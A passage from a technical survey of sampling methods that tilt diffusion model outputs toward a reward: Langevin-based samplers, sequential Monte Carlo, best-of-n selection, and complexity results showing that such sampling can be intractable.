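d/dτ KL(q‖π_t) ≤ −½ E_q‖∇ log(q/π_t)‖² + E_q‖b_t‖²/(2S²).

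If π_t satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality with constant C_t, the first term on the right is at most −C_t KL(q‖π_t). Adding up over a run of length ST gives, for large S and up to constant factors,

KL(q‖p*) ≲ exp(−SΛ) KL(q_start‖π_T) + 𝒜/(2S).

Here Λ is the integral of C_t over the path, and 𝒜 is the integral of the average of ‖b_t‖² under π_t. The contraction term describes how the error from a wrong starting distribution decays. It shrinks exponentially in S even if only some of the intermediate targets satisfy the log-Sobolev inequality, and the very noisy ones usually do. 𝒜 measures how far and how fast probability has to move. Its contribution shrinks only as 1/S, but this rate doesn't require the inequality. To replace averages under q with averages under π_t, Nitanda and colleagues also assume that very large velocities are exponentially rare.

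In the N(4,1) example, 𝒜 is 4, so the bound allows a divergence of about 0.2 at S = 10. The actual divergence is 0.018, because contraction also removes much of the error that the moving target adds.

With a finite step size, SALD needs a number of steps proportional to ε⁻⁶ to guarantee a KL divergence of at most ε². The slowdown must grow as ε⁻² and the step size must shrink as ε⁴, and the number of steps is proportional to the slowdown divided by the step size. Halving the guaranteed divergence therefore takes eight times as many steps. Wei Guo and colleagues, whose earlier analysis introduced the slowed sampler, found the same exponent for the KL divergence with the two distributions swapped. They needed no log-Sobolev inequality, but they assumed that the samples start exactly on the path.

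### Using the base model's own motion

SALD spends much of its time reproducing motion that the base model already knows. In the N(4,1) example there is no reward, and an ordinary diffusion sampler would reach the right mean without any slowdown. The velocity-aware version, VA-SALD, adds this motion back:

dX = [c_t(X)/S + (g_t²/2) ∇ log π_t(X)] dτ + g_t dB.

The field c_t moves the sample like a deterministic diffusion step, slowed by a factor of S. The remaining terms form a Langevin step, where g_t² is the variance of the noise added per unit of time. VA-SALD is thus a predictor–corrector sampler that takes both steps at once. Without a guide, it follows the base model's noised marginals at any speed, so slowing down does not itself add error.

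Nitanda and colleagues consider setting c_t either to the velocity of the base model's deterministic sampler or to that velocity plus (g_t²/2)∇f_t, which guides the predictor too. With the guided velocity and S = 1, VA-SALD is the ordinary guided diffusion sampler with fresh noise. If f_t is also the soft value, it is the exact guided sampler. Raising S adds Langevin correction.

In the Gaussian example, the correction removes the bias of the Tweedie estimate. The guide is the reward of the predicted clean sample, the schedule is again a_t = exp(−t/2), and the samples start from pure noise. The correct distribution is N(1.5, 0.5).

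| Slowdown S | Base velocity | Guided velocity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | N(1.18, 0.63) | N(1.90, 0.43) |
| 4 | N(1.47, 0.53) | N(1.66, 0.47) |
| 10 | N(1.50, 0.51) | N(1.57, 0.49) |

At S = 1, the tilt is too weak with the base velocity and too strong with the guided velocity. Both samplers approach the target as S grows, although neither computes ∇V_t.

The bound for VA-SALD has the same form as the one for SALD, but its path cost includes only the motion that c_t leaves out. The path cost is zero with the guided velocity if the guide is the soft value. It is also zero with the base velocity if the guide stays constant along every deterministic path of the base model. In that second case, f_t(x) is λ times the reward of the output that the deterministic sampler would reach from x. The starting noise is then already tilted, and the difficulty shifts to drawing the right starting points.

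### The choice of intermediate guides

Nobody knows in general how to choose the guides for a given reward so that the path cost is small, and Nitanda and colleagues leave the question open. The choice can matter a lot, as in the two-mode example, where tilting should raise the share of the right mode from 50% to 73%. If the guide is the reward of the noisy sample, x/8, the tilt grows as the modes move apart. The right mode has only 68% of the probability when the modes are at about ±3, and the remaining five percentage points have to cross an increasingly empty gap. The sampler has to be very slow at that stage, or the weights freeze at the wrong values.

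If the guide is the reward of the predicted clean sample, the right mode already has 73% of the probability by the time the modes have separated, because the prediction depends mainly on which mode the noisy sample belongs to. Very little probability then has to cross between modes at low noise. The Tweedie estimate can therefore guide Langevin steps well, even though it is a biased estimate of the guidance term. Using it requires a backward pass through the base network.

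### Tests of SALD

Two tests in two dimensions compare SALD and VA-SALD with DOIT, which estimates the guidance term from the rewards of several candidate next steps. In the first, the base is a mixture of two normal distributions and the guide favours points near two interlocking crescents. In the second, the base is a ring of eight normal distributions and the guide penalises the four on the left. The table gives the KL divergence from the tilted target. A run takes 1,000 steps at S = 1 and 100,000 at S = 100, and DOIT uses the same total number of candidate evaluations.

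| Test | Method | S = 1 | S = 10 | S = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescents | SALD | 0.715 | 0.516 | 0.511 |
| Crescents | VA-SALD | 0.556 | 0.528 | 0.518 |
| Crescents | DOIT | 1.267 | 1.257 | 1.270 |
| Ring | SALD | 1.547 | 1.005 | 1.032 |
| Ring | VA-SALD | 1.015 | 1.014 | 1.022 |
| Ring | DOIT | 2.198 | 2.222 | 2.181 |

On the ring, VA-SALD gets as close to the target with 1,000 steps as SALD does with 10,000. DOIT does not improve with more steps, which is consistent with its guidance being biased. It reaches slightly lower average penalties than the other two methods, so it does better on the reward, but it stays further from the target distribution.

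The comparison puts DOIT at a disadvantage in two ways. This version of DOIT evaluates the reward of the noisy candidates directly, whereas the original first predicts a clean sample from each. It also produces only 2,500 samples, compared with 10,000 for the other methods. Neither SALD nor VA-SALD reaches a divergence close to zero, which Nitanda and colleagues attribute mainly to the finite number of samples. If they are right, DOIT's smaller sample could account for part of its larger divergence.

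VA-SALD was also tested on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with the base velocity and S = 4. It was guided by the reward of the noisy sample, averaged over small random changes. Estimating the gradient of this average took 32 reward evaluations per step, or 5,120 per image over 160 steps. Over four prompts with ten images each, the average aesthetic score was 6.41, compared with 6.17 for an ordinary guided sampler with the same gradient estimates and number of steps. VA-SALD also had the highest PickScore for every prompt, but it had the highest CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, for only two of the four. In the aesthetic runs, its images were less varied than the ordinary guided sampler's for three prompts.

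Nitanda and colleagues acknowledge that these results are illustrations, given so few prompts. They also do not test convergence to p*. The sampler rescales the rewards at every step by their mean and spread among the 32 evaluations, so the strength of 8 does not correspond to a fixed λ. The theory also assumes exact scores and an exact gradient of the guide.

### Annealing the measurement noise

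Errors in the learned score are the main concern of Xun and colleagues, who sample images given a noisy measurement y = Ax + noise of variance v. Their intermediate targets never add noise to the image. They make the measurement noisier instead:

1. Choose variances v_1 > v_2 > … > v_N = v, with v_1 so large that the measurement says almost nothing about the image.
2. Starting from y_N = y, add just enough noise at each stage to get measurements y_(N−1), …, y_1 with these variances.
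3. Draw x from the base model by ordinary diffusion sampling.
4. For each stage from 2 to N, run Langevin dynamics for a short time with the score ∇ log p(x) + Aᵀ(y_i − Ax)/v_i.

The factor 1/v_i acts as λ. It rises from near zero to its full value, so each target is close to the previous one and a short run is enough to reach it.

Short runs keep the samples where the score is accurate. Let e(x) be the size of the score error at x, and let q be the distribution of the samples at some moment, averaged over possible measurements. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

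E_q[e²] ≤ √(E_p[(q/p)²] · E_p[e⁴]).

The first factor measures how far the distribution of the samples, q, is from the base distribution, p. The second is the average fourth power of the error under p, which is why Xun and colleagues assume an L⁴ bound. In their N(0,1) example, with measurement noise of variance 0.01, a single long Langevin run reduces the variance of q to about 0.5 before it rises again. In 1,000 dimensions, E_p[(q/p)²] is then about 10⁶², and the inequality gives no useful limit. If annealing keeps the variance above 0.99, E_p[(q/p)²] is at most 1.05.

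Xun and colleagues prove that the algorithm gets within any chosen error of the posterior, on average over measurements, if the base distribution is strongly log-concave with a smooth score and the L⁴ error is small enough. The number of steps is polynomial in the dimension, the size of the measurement, its signal-to-noise ratio and the inverse of the chosen error.

If the sampler starts from a rough estimate close to the answer (a warm start), the distribution only has to be nearly log-concave locally. For example, if points are spread evenly around a circle with a little noise of width w, their distribution is very far from log-concave near the centre but nearly log-concave within a band of width about w around the circle. From a warm start, the sampler only has to explore a short stretch of that band.

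The warm start may lie off the band, where the learned score is unreliable, so the algorithm adds Gaussian noise to it and runs the diffusion sampler down from that noise level, which yields a realistic image nearby. Annealed Langevin steps then make the image agree with the measurement. With a suitably accurate warm start, this takes polynomial time, even though sampling from the posterior without one can be intractable.

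In experiments on 1,000 photographs of faces, diffusion posterior sampling supplied the warm starts. The tasks were filling in missing pixels, sharpening blurred images and increasing resolution fourfold. Spending more time on annealed Langevin steps brought the reconstructions closer to the true photographs in all three tasks but worsened the Fréchet Inception Distance. An exact posterior sampler would reproduce the distribution of the photographs when averaged over measurements, so the worsening distance suggests some bias remains. For missing pixels, annealed Langevin with small enough steps did better than diffusion posterior sampling on both measures.

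The L⁴ guarantee does not carry over to a fixed reward, such as a preference model, which offers no average over measurements.

### Sampling the starting noise

Langevin dynamics can also run in the space of starting noise. Let G(z) be the output that a deterministic sampler reaches from starting noise z. The base distribution p is by definition the distribution of G(z) when z is drawn from N(0,I). If z instead has density proportional to

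exp(−‖z‖²/2 + λ r(G(z))),

then G(z) follows p* exactly. This density is known up to a constant, so the Metropolis test needs no integral of a learned score. But every gradient has to pass back through the whole sampling run.

*Ψ-Sampler* (Yoon, Min and colleagues, 2025) replaces G(z) with the clean sample that the network predicts from z in one step. For most diffusion models this prediction would be close to a blurred average of all images. It is much better in models such as FLUX, which are trained to follow nearly straight paths from noise to image. Because the prediction is still approximate, Ψ-Sampler uses the Langevin walk only to choose starting points. It then runs a guided sampler that starts from these points and resamples the better candidates.

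The space has 65,536 dimensions for FLUX, and ordinary Langevin proposals fail there. Take the step z + (ε/2)∇ log π(z) + √ε ξ, where ξ is fresh standard normal noise. With no reward, it raises the variance of each coordinate from 1 to 1 + ε²/4. At ε = 0.5 this adds about 4,096 to the squared length of z, which normally varies by only about 362, so the Metropolis test rejects nearly every proposal. The preconditioned Crank–Nicolson proposal avoids the problem by evaluating the Gaussian part of the drift halfway between the old and new points. Solving for the new point gives

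z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) (ξ + (√ε/2) λ ∇r(x̂_0(z))), with ρ = (1 − ε/4)/(1 + ε/4).

Since ρ² and 1 − ρ² sum to 1, this proposal leaves N(0,I) unchanged for any step size in any dimension, so the Metropolis test has to correct only for the reward. Yoon and colleagues could use ε = 0.5, while ordinary Langevin proposals needed ε = 0.05 for a reasonable chance of acceptance.

They tested five ways of choosing the starting points, each followed by the same guided sampler. The tasks were placing objects in given boxes, drawing a given number of objects, and raising the aesthetic score. For the first two tasks, the table shows results from a detection or counting network that the sampler did not use.

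| Starting points | Overlap with boxes | Average counting error | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard noise | 0.402 | 5.3 | 6.85 |
| Best of many random draws | 0.427 | 3.7 | 6.88 |
| Langevin, no Metropolis test | 0.374 | 4.8 | 6.87 |
| Langevin with Metropolis test | 0.401 | 3.6 | 6.91 |
| Ψ-Sampler | 0.471 | 2.9 | 7.01 |

All five had the same budget of 1,000 network evaluations per run, or 500 for the aesthetic task, and the last four used half of it to find starting points. An unguided run of 25 steps takes 25 evaluations. On two of the three tasks, selecting the best random draws is simpler than ordinary Langevin dynamics and works nearly as well or better, so the gain depends on the proposal as much as on tilting the noise. The method also requires a differentiable reward.

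### Inner steps for planning and inpainting

Zhang and colleagues used Langevin steps to plan routes through mazes. Their base model generates a whole route at once, and the reward penalises points inside walls. Avoiding these points does not guarantee a valid route, because the line between two permitted points may still cross a wall. Ordinary sampling rarely succeeded on the hardest journeys, between opposite corners of a large maze. Each run had 16 noise levels, with two Langevin steps per level in one maze and six in a larger one. This takes 32 and 96 calls to the base network, respectively, instead of 16. The success rate rose with the number of Langevin steps, and it passed 90% in both mazes once the planner also searched over several candidate routes.

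On nine simulated locomotion tasks, the same approach averaged 86.1 points, compared with 86.6 for a method that trains a separate guidance network for noisy actions. These results are weak evidence about repeated Langevin steps, because seven of the nine tasks used only one guided step per noise level and the sampler also picked the best of two or four candidates.

Inpainting, the filling in of a hidden part of an image, is a case in which the freedom to choose the path helps directly. A common approach keeps the known pixels at their correct values plus the right amount of noise, and takes Langevin steps on the hidden ones. The known pixels then never respond to the hidden ones, so a poor guess for the hidden part can get stuck. Zheng, Lan and Wang (2025), in *LanPaint*, let both parts move. If y_0 denotes the known pixels and y_t their noisy version, the known part follows

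(1 + w)(a_t y_0 − y_t)/σ_t² − w ∇_y log p_t(x_t, y_t),

where x_t is the noisy hidden part and w is a setting. Different values of w give different intermediate targets, but at noise level zero the known pixels are back at y_0 and the hidden ones follow their correct conditional distribution. LanPaint also gives the walk momentum. On a two-dimensional mixture of normal distributions, six steps with momentum reached the same KL divergence as 20 ordinary Langevin steps.

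On ImageNet photographs with a hidden box in the centre, Zheng and colleagues measured the perceptual distance between the filled-in image and the original, where lower is better. With 20 noise levels and ten inner steps at each, LanPaint scored 0.193 and ordinary Langevin steps scored 0.221. With five inner steps at each level, LanPaint still scored 0.197, using about 100 inner steps per image, each with at least one call to the base network, on top of the 20 diffusion steps. RePaint, an earlier method whose repeated noising and denoising also approximates Langevin dynamics, typically used 250 noise levels with 20 inner iterations at each. Plausible fillings score better on this measure, but a correct conditional sampler would often produce something different from the original. The two-dimensional test, where LanPaint had the lowest KL divergence of the six methods compared, is better evidence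 that it samples the right distribution.

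## Correcting samples by weighting and selection

Langevin steps correct a biased sampler by moving its samples. Weighting instead changes how much each sample counts, and selection keeps some samples and drops the rest. Both methods need only reward values, so they work with rewards that have no gradient, such as those computed by docking programs.

### Weighting and rejecting finished outputs

Importance sampling draws n outputs from the base model, gives each the weight exp(λ r(x)), and picks one with probability proportional to its weight. As n grows, the distribution of the chosen output approaches p*. If the outputs come from another sampler with density q, the weight is p(x) exp(λ r(x))/q(x).

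Rejection sampling needs an upper limit r_max on the reward. It draws an output from the base model, accepts it with probability exp(λ(r(x) − r_max)), and otherwise draws again. Accepted outputs follow p* exactly.

Both methods waste most of their draws when λ is large. Write Z(λ) for E_p[exp(λ r)]. Rejection sampling accepts a share Z(λ) exp(−λ r_max) of its draws. For importance sampling, the usual measure is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is roughly the number of equally weighted samples that would be as informative. As a share of n, it approaches Z(λ)²/Z(2λ). In the Gaussian example with base N(0,1) and reward −(x − 3)²/2, these shares are:

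| Strength λ | Accepted by rejection sampling | Effective share in importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5% | 19% |
| 10 | 0.50% | 0.85% |
| 100 | 0.12% | 0.17% |

Both methods waste far more draws in higher dimensions. If an output has ten independent coordinates, each with this base and this reward, both shares are raised to the tenth power. Even at λ = 1, rejection sampling then needs about 190 billion draws per accepted output, and importance sampling needs about 14 million draws to be equivalent to one sample from p*.

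### Sequential Monte Carlo

Applying the weights in stages wastes far fewer samples. With base N(0,1), reward x and λ = 3, weighting everything at once gives an effective sample size of e⁻⁹, or 0.012%, of the samples drawn. If λ instead rises in nine steps of 1/3, the effective sample size at each step is e^(−1/9), or 89%, provided the samples spread out over the current target before the next step.

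In a diffusion sampler, the noise levels supply the stages. Let V̂_t be an estimate of the soft value, with V̂_0 = λ r, and let q(x_s | x_t) be the density of the sampler's move from noise level t to a lower level s. This move, the proposal, may include guidance. Sequential Monte Carlo then works as follows:

1. Draw K samples, called particles, from the starting noise, and give each the weight exp(V̂_T(x_T)).
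2. Resample by drawing K new particles from the current ones, with probabilities proportional to their weights. This duplicates some particles and drops others. Reset all the weights to one.
3. Move each particle to the next noise level with the proposal q.
4. Give each particle the weight [p(x_s | x_t)/q(x_s | x_t)] · exp(V̂_s(x_s) − V̂_t(x_t)).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the noise is gone, then resample once more.

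Resampling at every noise level is unnecessary. If the sampler skips it, each particle's new weight multiplies its old one.

The intermediate estimates cancel in the product of the weights along any path from noise to output, leaving exp(λ r(x_0)) times the ratio of the path's probability under the base sampler to its probability under the proposal. The particles therefore converge to p* as K grows, even if V̂_t is inaccurate. In the Gaussian example, a sampler that adds fresh noise and uses the Tweedie estimate produces N(1.90, 0.43), and the weights correct this to N(1.5, 0.5). The correction needs a sampler that adds fresh noise, because a deterministic move has no density and would never separate copies of a particle.

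How many particles this takes depends on how accurate V̂_t is. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) restates the known result that the weights have zero variance if V̂_t is the exact soft value and the proposal is Doob's h-transform. With a poor estimate, resampling can drop the wrong particles. In the earlier example, one noisy image has a 1% chance of reward 10 and the other has a certain reward of 1. Resampling with exact soft values copies the first about 81 times as often as the second, but resampling with expected rewards copies it only 41% as often as the second. Later weights can correct for this only if some particles of the first kind survive.

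### From twisted proposals to learned ones

Luhuan Wu and colleagues introduced the twisted diffusion sampler in 2023 to make conditional sampling asymptotically exact. Its V̂_t is the reward of the clean sample predicted by Tweedie's formula. The sampler uses the gradient of V̂_t in its proposal and corrects for errors in the estimate with weights.

Feynman–Kac steering, which Raghav Singhal and colleagues introduced in January 2025, does not use the reward's gradient. It proposes particles with the base sampler and weights them using the rewards of their predicted clean images. One version weights each particle by the change in predicted reward since the last resampling. Another uses the highest predicted reward so far, which protects particles that had high predicted rewards earlier.

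Feynman–Kac correctors, by Marta Skreta and colleagues (2025), compute the weights from scores the sampler already has. For classifier-free guidance with scale w, the logarithm of each particle's weight grows at the rate

(g²/2) w(w − 1) ‖∇ log p_t(x | y) − ∇ log p_t(x)‖²,

where g² is the variance of the noise added per unit of time. The weights make up for the failure of a guided step to carry one noise level's guided distribution into the next. In the one-dimensional example that Bradley and Nakkiran solve, the guided sampler has a variance of 0.39 at w = 3 instead of the correct 0.50. The two scores differ most far from the centre, so the weights favour outlying samples and widen the distribution.

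V̂_t is a poor estimate at high noise, so the tempered sampler of Sunwoo Kim and colleagues (ICLR 2025) multiplies it by a factor that rises from zero to one as the noise falls. The last weight still uses the full reward, so the target remains p*. Ψ-Sampler (2025) improves the starting particles of this kind of sampler.

The trust-region method of Wang and colleagues, TRI-TSMC, learns V̂_t for a given reward and uses it in the proposal, while the base model stays frozen. Each round runs sequential Monte Carlo with the current V̂_t and computes the weight of every complete path. If a few weights dominate, fitting a network to them would be unstable, so the method first raises all the weights to a power between zero and one. For example, weights of 1 and 100 become 1 and 10 at a power of one half. A limit on the KL divergence from the current sampler determines the power. The network then learns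 to make the more heavily weighted paths more likely. Wang and colleagues prove that the exact version of this update never moves away from the target, but the proof doesn't cover the error in fitting the network.

TRI-TSMC was tested on Stable Diffusion v1.5 with ImageReward as the reward, using 100 denoising steps and resampling at five of them. It used four particles in each round and eight in total. The main comparison was with best-of-n, which draws n outputs independently and keeps the one with the highest reward.

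| Method | Images or particles | ImageReward | HPS | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | 0.233 | 0.246 | 0.428 |
| Best-of-n | 4 | 0.750 | 0.267 | 0.599 |
| Feynman–Kac steering | 4 | 0.718 | 0.261 | 0.553 |
| Best-of-n | 8 | 0.945 | 0.276 | 0.670 |
| Feynman–Kac steering | 8 | 0.930 | 0.270 | 0.630 |
| TRI-TSMC | 8 | 0.979 | 0.270 | 0.601 |

The ImageReward and HPS columns give the score of the best image in each set. At both sizes, Feynman–Kac steering scored below best-of-n on all three measures. TRI-TSMC had the highest ImageReward, but best-of-8 did better on GenEval and HPS, two measures that neither method used for selection. The comparison matches the number of sampled paths but doesn't count the compute used to train the network.

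### Loss of diversity

Resampling copies particles, so the final set can descend from very few starting particles. With four particles and five rounds of resampling, any two final particles share a starting particle with probability 1 − (3/4)⁵, or 76%, even if the weights are always equal. With 16 particles, the probability is 28%. Unequal weights raise both probabilities. Fresh noise separates the copies, but copies made late in sampling differ only in detail.

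Wang and colleagues found that the share of distinct word pairs in a text model's output fell from 0.92 without steering to 0.83 with Feynman–Kac steering and 0.77 with TRI-TSMC.

The effect also reduces the quality of the best image. *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows this on Stable Diffusion v1.5. With four particles and the DDIM sampler, which in its standard form adds no fresh noise, the best ImageReward score averaged 0.636 for sequential Monte Carlo and 0.682 for plain best-of-4. With a sampler that adds noise, sequential Monte Carlo scored higher, at 0.826 against 0.742.

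Many implementations limit the damage by resampling only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold, often K/2. With two particles, that threshold is one, and the effective sample size can never fall below one, so the sampler never resamples and amounts to best-of-2. That may be why the two methods had identical scores at n = 2 in all four settings of the test.

### The distribution of best-of-n

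Best-of-n depends only on the order of the rewards. Let F(r) be the share of base outputs with a reward below r. If ties have probability zero, the selected output has density

n F(r(x))ⁿ⁻¹ p(x).

The tilted density has exp(λ r(x))/Z in place of n F(r(x))ⁿ⁻¹. Doubling every reward therefore changes p* but not the output of best-of-n.

The KL divergence from the base model doesn't depend on the reward at all. Under the base model, u = F(r(x)) is uniform between zero and one, so the divergence is the average of log(n uⁿ⁻¹) over the density n uⁿ⁻¹:

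KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

With ties the true value can be lower, and Ahmad Beirami and colleagues have proved that the formula is then an upper bound.

For the base N(0,1) and reward x, best-of-n comes close to the smallest divergence possible for its mean reward:

| n | Mean reward | Variance | KL of best-of-n | KL of the tilt with the same mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
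| 10 | 1.54 | 0.34 | 1.40 | 1.18 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.18 | 3.62 | 3.14 |

The extra divergence, between 15 and 21%, arises because the selected samples have a narrower spread than the tilted distribution, which keeps a variance of 1. Computation is the greater difficulty. With n draws for each output kept, the divergence is about log n − 1 for large n, so reaching a divergence of 10 takes about 60,000 draws per output.

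### Choosing between separated modes

Selection can move probability between modes that gradient guidance can't connect. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove this for a base with two equal normal modes, at −μ and μ, and a step reward that is −R below zero and 0 above it. Three methods give the following shares of outputs above zero:

- the exact tilt: 1/(1 + exp(−λR))
- guidance by the averaged reward gradient, with any finite number of lookahead samples: 1/2
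- best-of-n applied to that guidance: 1 − 2⁻ⁿ

The step reward has zero gradient everywhere except at the jump, so guidance has no effect and half the outputs still land above zero. Best-of-n fails only if all n outputs land below zero. In a simulation with 1,000 groups, the share above zero was 74.0% for n = 2 and 93.1% for n = 4, compared with 75% and 93.75% in theory.

But the share of p* above zero equals best-of-n's share, 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, only if exp(λR) = 2ⁿ − 1. At λR = 1, the tilt puts 73% of its mass above zero, close to the 75% from best-of-2 but well below the roughly 94% from best-of-4. As R shrinks towards zero, the tilt's share returns to 50%, but best-of-4's stays the same. The theorem also applies only to methods that use the reward's gradient. The REINFORCE estimate and sequential Monte Carlo use reward values, so they would respond to the step.

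In a second test, the base model samples evenly from the 18 filled squares of a two-dimensional checkerboard. The reward is a smooth bump with a maximum of 1 near the centre, and λ = 10. Rejection sampling provides exact samples for comparison. The project page of Dandapanthula and Boffi gives the mean reward and the total variance of the outputs:

| Method | Mean reward | Total variance |
|---|---|---|
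| Exact tilt | 0.914 | 0.457 |
| Guidance, one lookahead sample | 0.764 | 1.930 |
| Guidance, eight lookahead samples | 0.804 | 1.397 |
| Guidance and best-of-2 | 0.914 | 0.520 |
| Guidance and best-of-4 | 0.978 | 0.107 |
| Damped guidance and best-of-4 | 0.920 | 0.429 |

Guidance alone leaves too many samples in distant squares. Best-of-2 comes close to the exact tilt, but best-of-4 without damping overshoots, giving less than a quarter of the correct variance. The right n therefore depends on the guidance, and the method provides no way to determine it without exact samples.

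On FLUX.1, selection mattered more than guidance. For the prompt with the "ECLIPSE DINER" sign, damped guidance gave the best result without selection, an average probability of 0.83 that the sign was readable. Taking the better of two unguided images gave 0.86. Taking the best of 16 gave 0.90 without guidance and 0.91 with damped guidance, a difference within the margin of error.

### Selecting during sampling

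Best-of-n uses most of its computation on outputs it discards. Blockwise selection chooses among candidates during denoising instead of waiting until the end. *CoDe* (Singh, Mukherjee et al., 2025) runs N independent continuations of the current sample for B denoising steps, keeps the one whose predicted clean image has the highest reward, and continues from there. If B covers the whole run, this is ordinary best-of-n. With B = 1, it selects at every step, as does the related method soft value-based decoding.

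In a test on a two-dimensional mixture of normal distributions, with a reward centred far from most of the probability, CoDe with N between 2 and 10 matched the win rates of best-of-n with n between 30 and 500 at equal KL divergence. The win rate is the share of samples whose reward is higher than the base model's.

Frequent selection can move the samples far from the base model. Each choice among N continuations adds at most log N − (N − 1)/N to the KL divergence. In a 500-step run with N = 2, selecting at every step could add at most 97, compared with 0.97 when selecting every 100 steps. In the mixture test, selecting at every step reduced the variance of the outputs to about 0.0001.

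The same tradeoff was milder for images. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, the reward was higher for images that compress to smaller files. Relative to the base model, the reward was 1.23 with best-of-n, 1.65 with CoDe and 1.83 with selection at every step. The Fréchet Inception Distance worsened by factors of 1.10, 2.12 and 2.86, respectively. Each image took 267 seconds with best-of-n, 489 with CoDe and 1,399 with selection at every step, so CoDe is faster than best-of-n only if it can use a smaller N.

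Best-of-N Guidance, the method of Kim, Kim and colleagues, keeps all the particles. At some noise levels, it finds the particle whose predicted clean image has the highest reward, x̂_best, and pulls every other particle towards it. With a_t = 1, it adds

(x̂_best − x̂_i)/σ_t²

to the score of particle i, multiplied by an adjustable scale. This takes no backward pass and no extra calls to the base network. The formula is the limit, as λ goes to infinity, of an importance-weighted guidance estimate built from the particles' own predictions. The method therefore has no fixed λ, and users control its strength by choosing the noise levels at which it acts.

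With four particles on Stable Diffusion v1.5 and fresh noise, the method's best image had an average ImageReward of 0.894, compared with 0.826 for sequential Monte Carlo. On the larger SDXL model, the two were almost equal, at 1.259 and 1.264. The method's average over all four images was 0.506, compared with 0.384 for LiDAR, and generating them took 8.1 seconds instead of 13.4. When HPSv2 was the reward, the average rose from 0.263 to 0.276, but the best of four rose only from 0.287 to 0.288.

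### Rejection at every step

Rejection sampling can also work one denoising step at a time. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a method that draws the next, less noisy sample from the base model and accepts it with probability exp(V̂_s(x_s) − b), where b is an upper limit on every soft value. If λ|r| never exceeds b, the number of draws per step can be as high as e^(2b), which is about 22,000 for rewards between −1 and 1 with λ = 5.

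Most of these draws are unnecessary, because the soft value changes little in one step. Suppose it is near 1 before a step and between 0.8 and 1.2 after it. The sampler then accepts about one draw in 55 with b = 5, but about four in five with b = 1.2. Madhow and colleagues therefore train a function that sets b from the current sample, allowing the next soft value to exceed b with a small probability δ. The sampler always accepts draws that exceed b, so they appear slightly less often than they should. A smaller δ reduces this error but requires more draws.

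One test of the method used a mixture with 95% of its probability in one mode, where only one base sample in a thousand received any reward. The method used 5.5 times as many model queries as unguided sampling, while stepwise rejection with a fixed b used 69 times as many. Best-of-n needed about seven times as many queries as the new method for a similar result. On a text model with 8 billion parameters, the new method needed 20 to 40% fewer queries than best-of-n.

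Both rejection samplers missed p* in the mixture test because the learned soft values were wrong. In sequential Monte Carlo, errors in V̂_t cancel along each path. In stepwise rejection they don't, because the sampler draws until it accepts something and never records how many draws that took. Liang and Yu (2026), in *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees*, bound the effect for a sampler that draws exactly from each tilted step. If ε is the root-mean-square error of the soft value and T the number of steps, no event's probability is wrong by more than

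½ exp(λ(r_max − r_min)) √T ε.

With 100 steps, a reward range of 1 and λ = 5, ε must be about 0.000013 to guarantee an error below one percentage point.

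## Which rewards can be sampled in reasonable time

Rejection sampling and sequential Monte Carlo can reach p* for any bounded reward, but the time they need may grow exponentially with the dimension. Moitra and colleagues study whether a better algorithm could avoid this when the base model's outputs lie in a ball of known radius and the algorithm can look up the exact score ∇ log p_t(x) at any point and noise level. The algorithm must produce samples within ε of p* in Wasserstein distance, in time polynomial in the dimension d, the radius and 1/ε. The ordinary diffusion sampler meets this standard when there is no reward, and the shifted-score sampler meets it for linear rewards. For more complicated rewards, whether an algorithm can meet it depends on the shape of the reward. Below, λ is absorbed into the reward.

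### Noisy measurements and one-way functions

A one-way function f is easy to compute but hard to invert. Given f(s), no fast algorithm can usually find an input that produces it. Much of cryptography assumes that such functions exist. *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (Gupta, Jalal and colleagues, 2024) uses one to build a base distribution that is easy to sample from but hard to tilt.

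The simplest attempt is a base model that outputs pairs x = (s, f(s)), where s is a random string of +1s and −1s. These pairs are easy to generate. Suppose y is a measurement of f(s) with a little noise. The reward is then the usual −‖y − Ax‖²/(2v), where A picks out the second half of x. A sample from p* contains a string s that produces the measured f(s), so a fast sampler would invert f.

This attempt is incomplete because the scores themselves may be hard to compute. At medium noise levels, many different pairs could have produced the same noisy point. The difficulty might then lie in building the base model rather than in tilting it. Gupta and colleagues fix this by hiding f(s) in fine detail. For each bit of f(s), the base model outputs a number drawn from a bell curve and rounded to a grid with a small spacing. If the bit is −1, the grid shifts by half a spacing.

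Noise larger than the spacing blurs both grids into the same bell curve, which hides f(s) and makes the score simple. At lower noise, s can still be read from the other coordinates, so a network can compute f(s) and then the score. A network of polynomial size can therefore approximate the score at every noise level. But a precise measurement still reveals which grid each number came from, and sampling from p* remains as hard as inverting f.

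If one-way functions exist, every algorithm needs more than polynomial time on this example. If some one-way functions take exponential time to invert, the time grows exponentially with the number of measured coordinates, m. Rejection sampling is then close to optimal, since for most measurements it takes about (C/√v)^m draws, where C is a constant. Gupta and colleagues point out that the result also applies to sequential Monte Carlo, so no polynomial number of particles is enough in general.

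### Rewards that depend on a single number

Bruna and Han (2024), in *Posterior Sampling with Denoising Oracles via Tilted Transport*, found a simpler hard case. The base distribution is uniform over the 2^d lists of d signs, each +1 or −1. The signs are independent, so the predicted clean value of coordinate i is tanh(a_t x_i/σ_t²), and the scores follow from Tweedie's formula. A quadratic reward can favor agreement or disagreement between each pair of signs, so the tilted distribution is an Ising model, which physicists use to describe magnets. Sampling from Ising models is intractable in general, under standard assumptions.

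Moitra and colleagues show that the problem can be hard even if the quadratic reward has rank one, which means that it depends on x through a single number. Their proof uses PARTITION, the problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers splits into two groups with equal sums. Take the list w = (3, 5, 6, 8). A list of signs x assigns each number to a group, and w·x is the difference between the two sums. The base is uniform over the 16 sign patterns, and the reward is

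r(x) = −(d + 5)(w·x)² = −9(w·x)².

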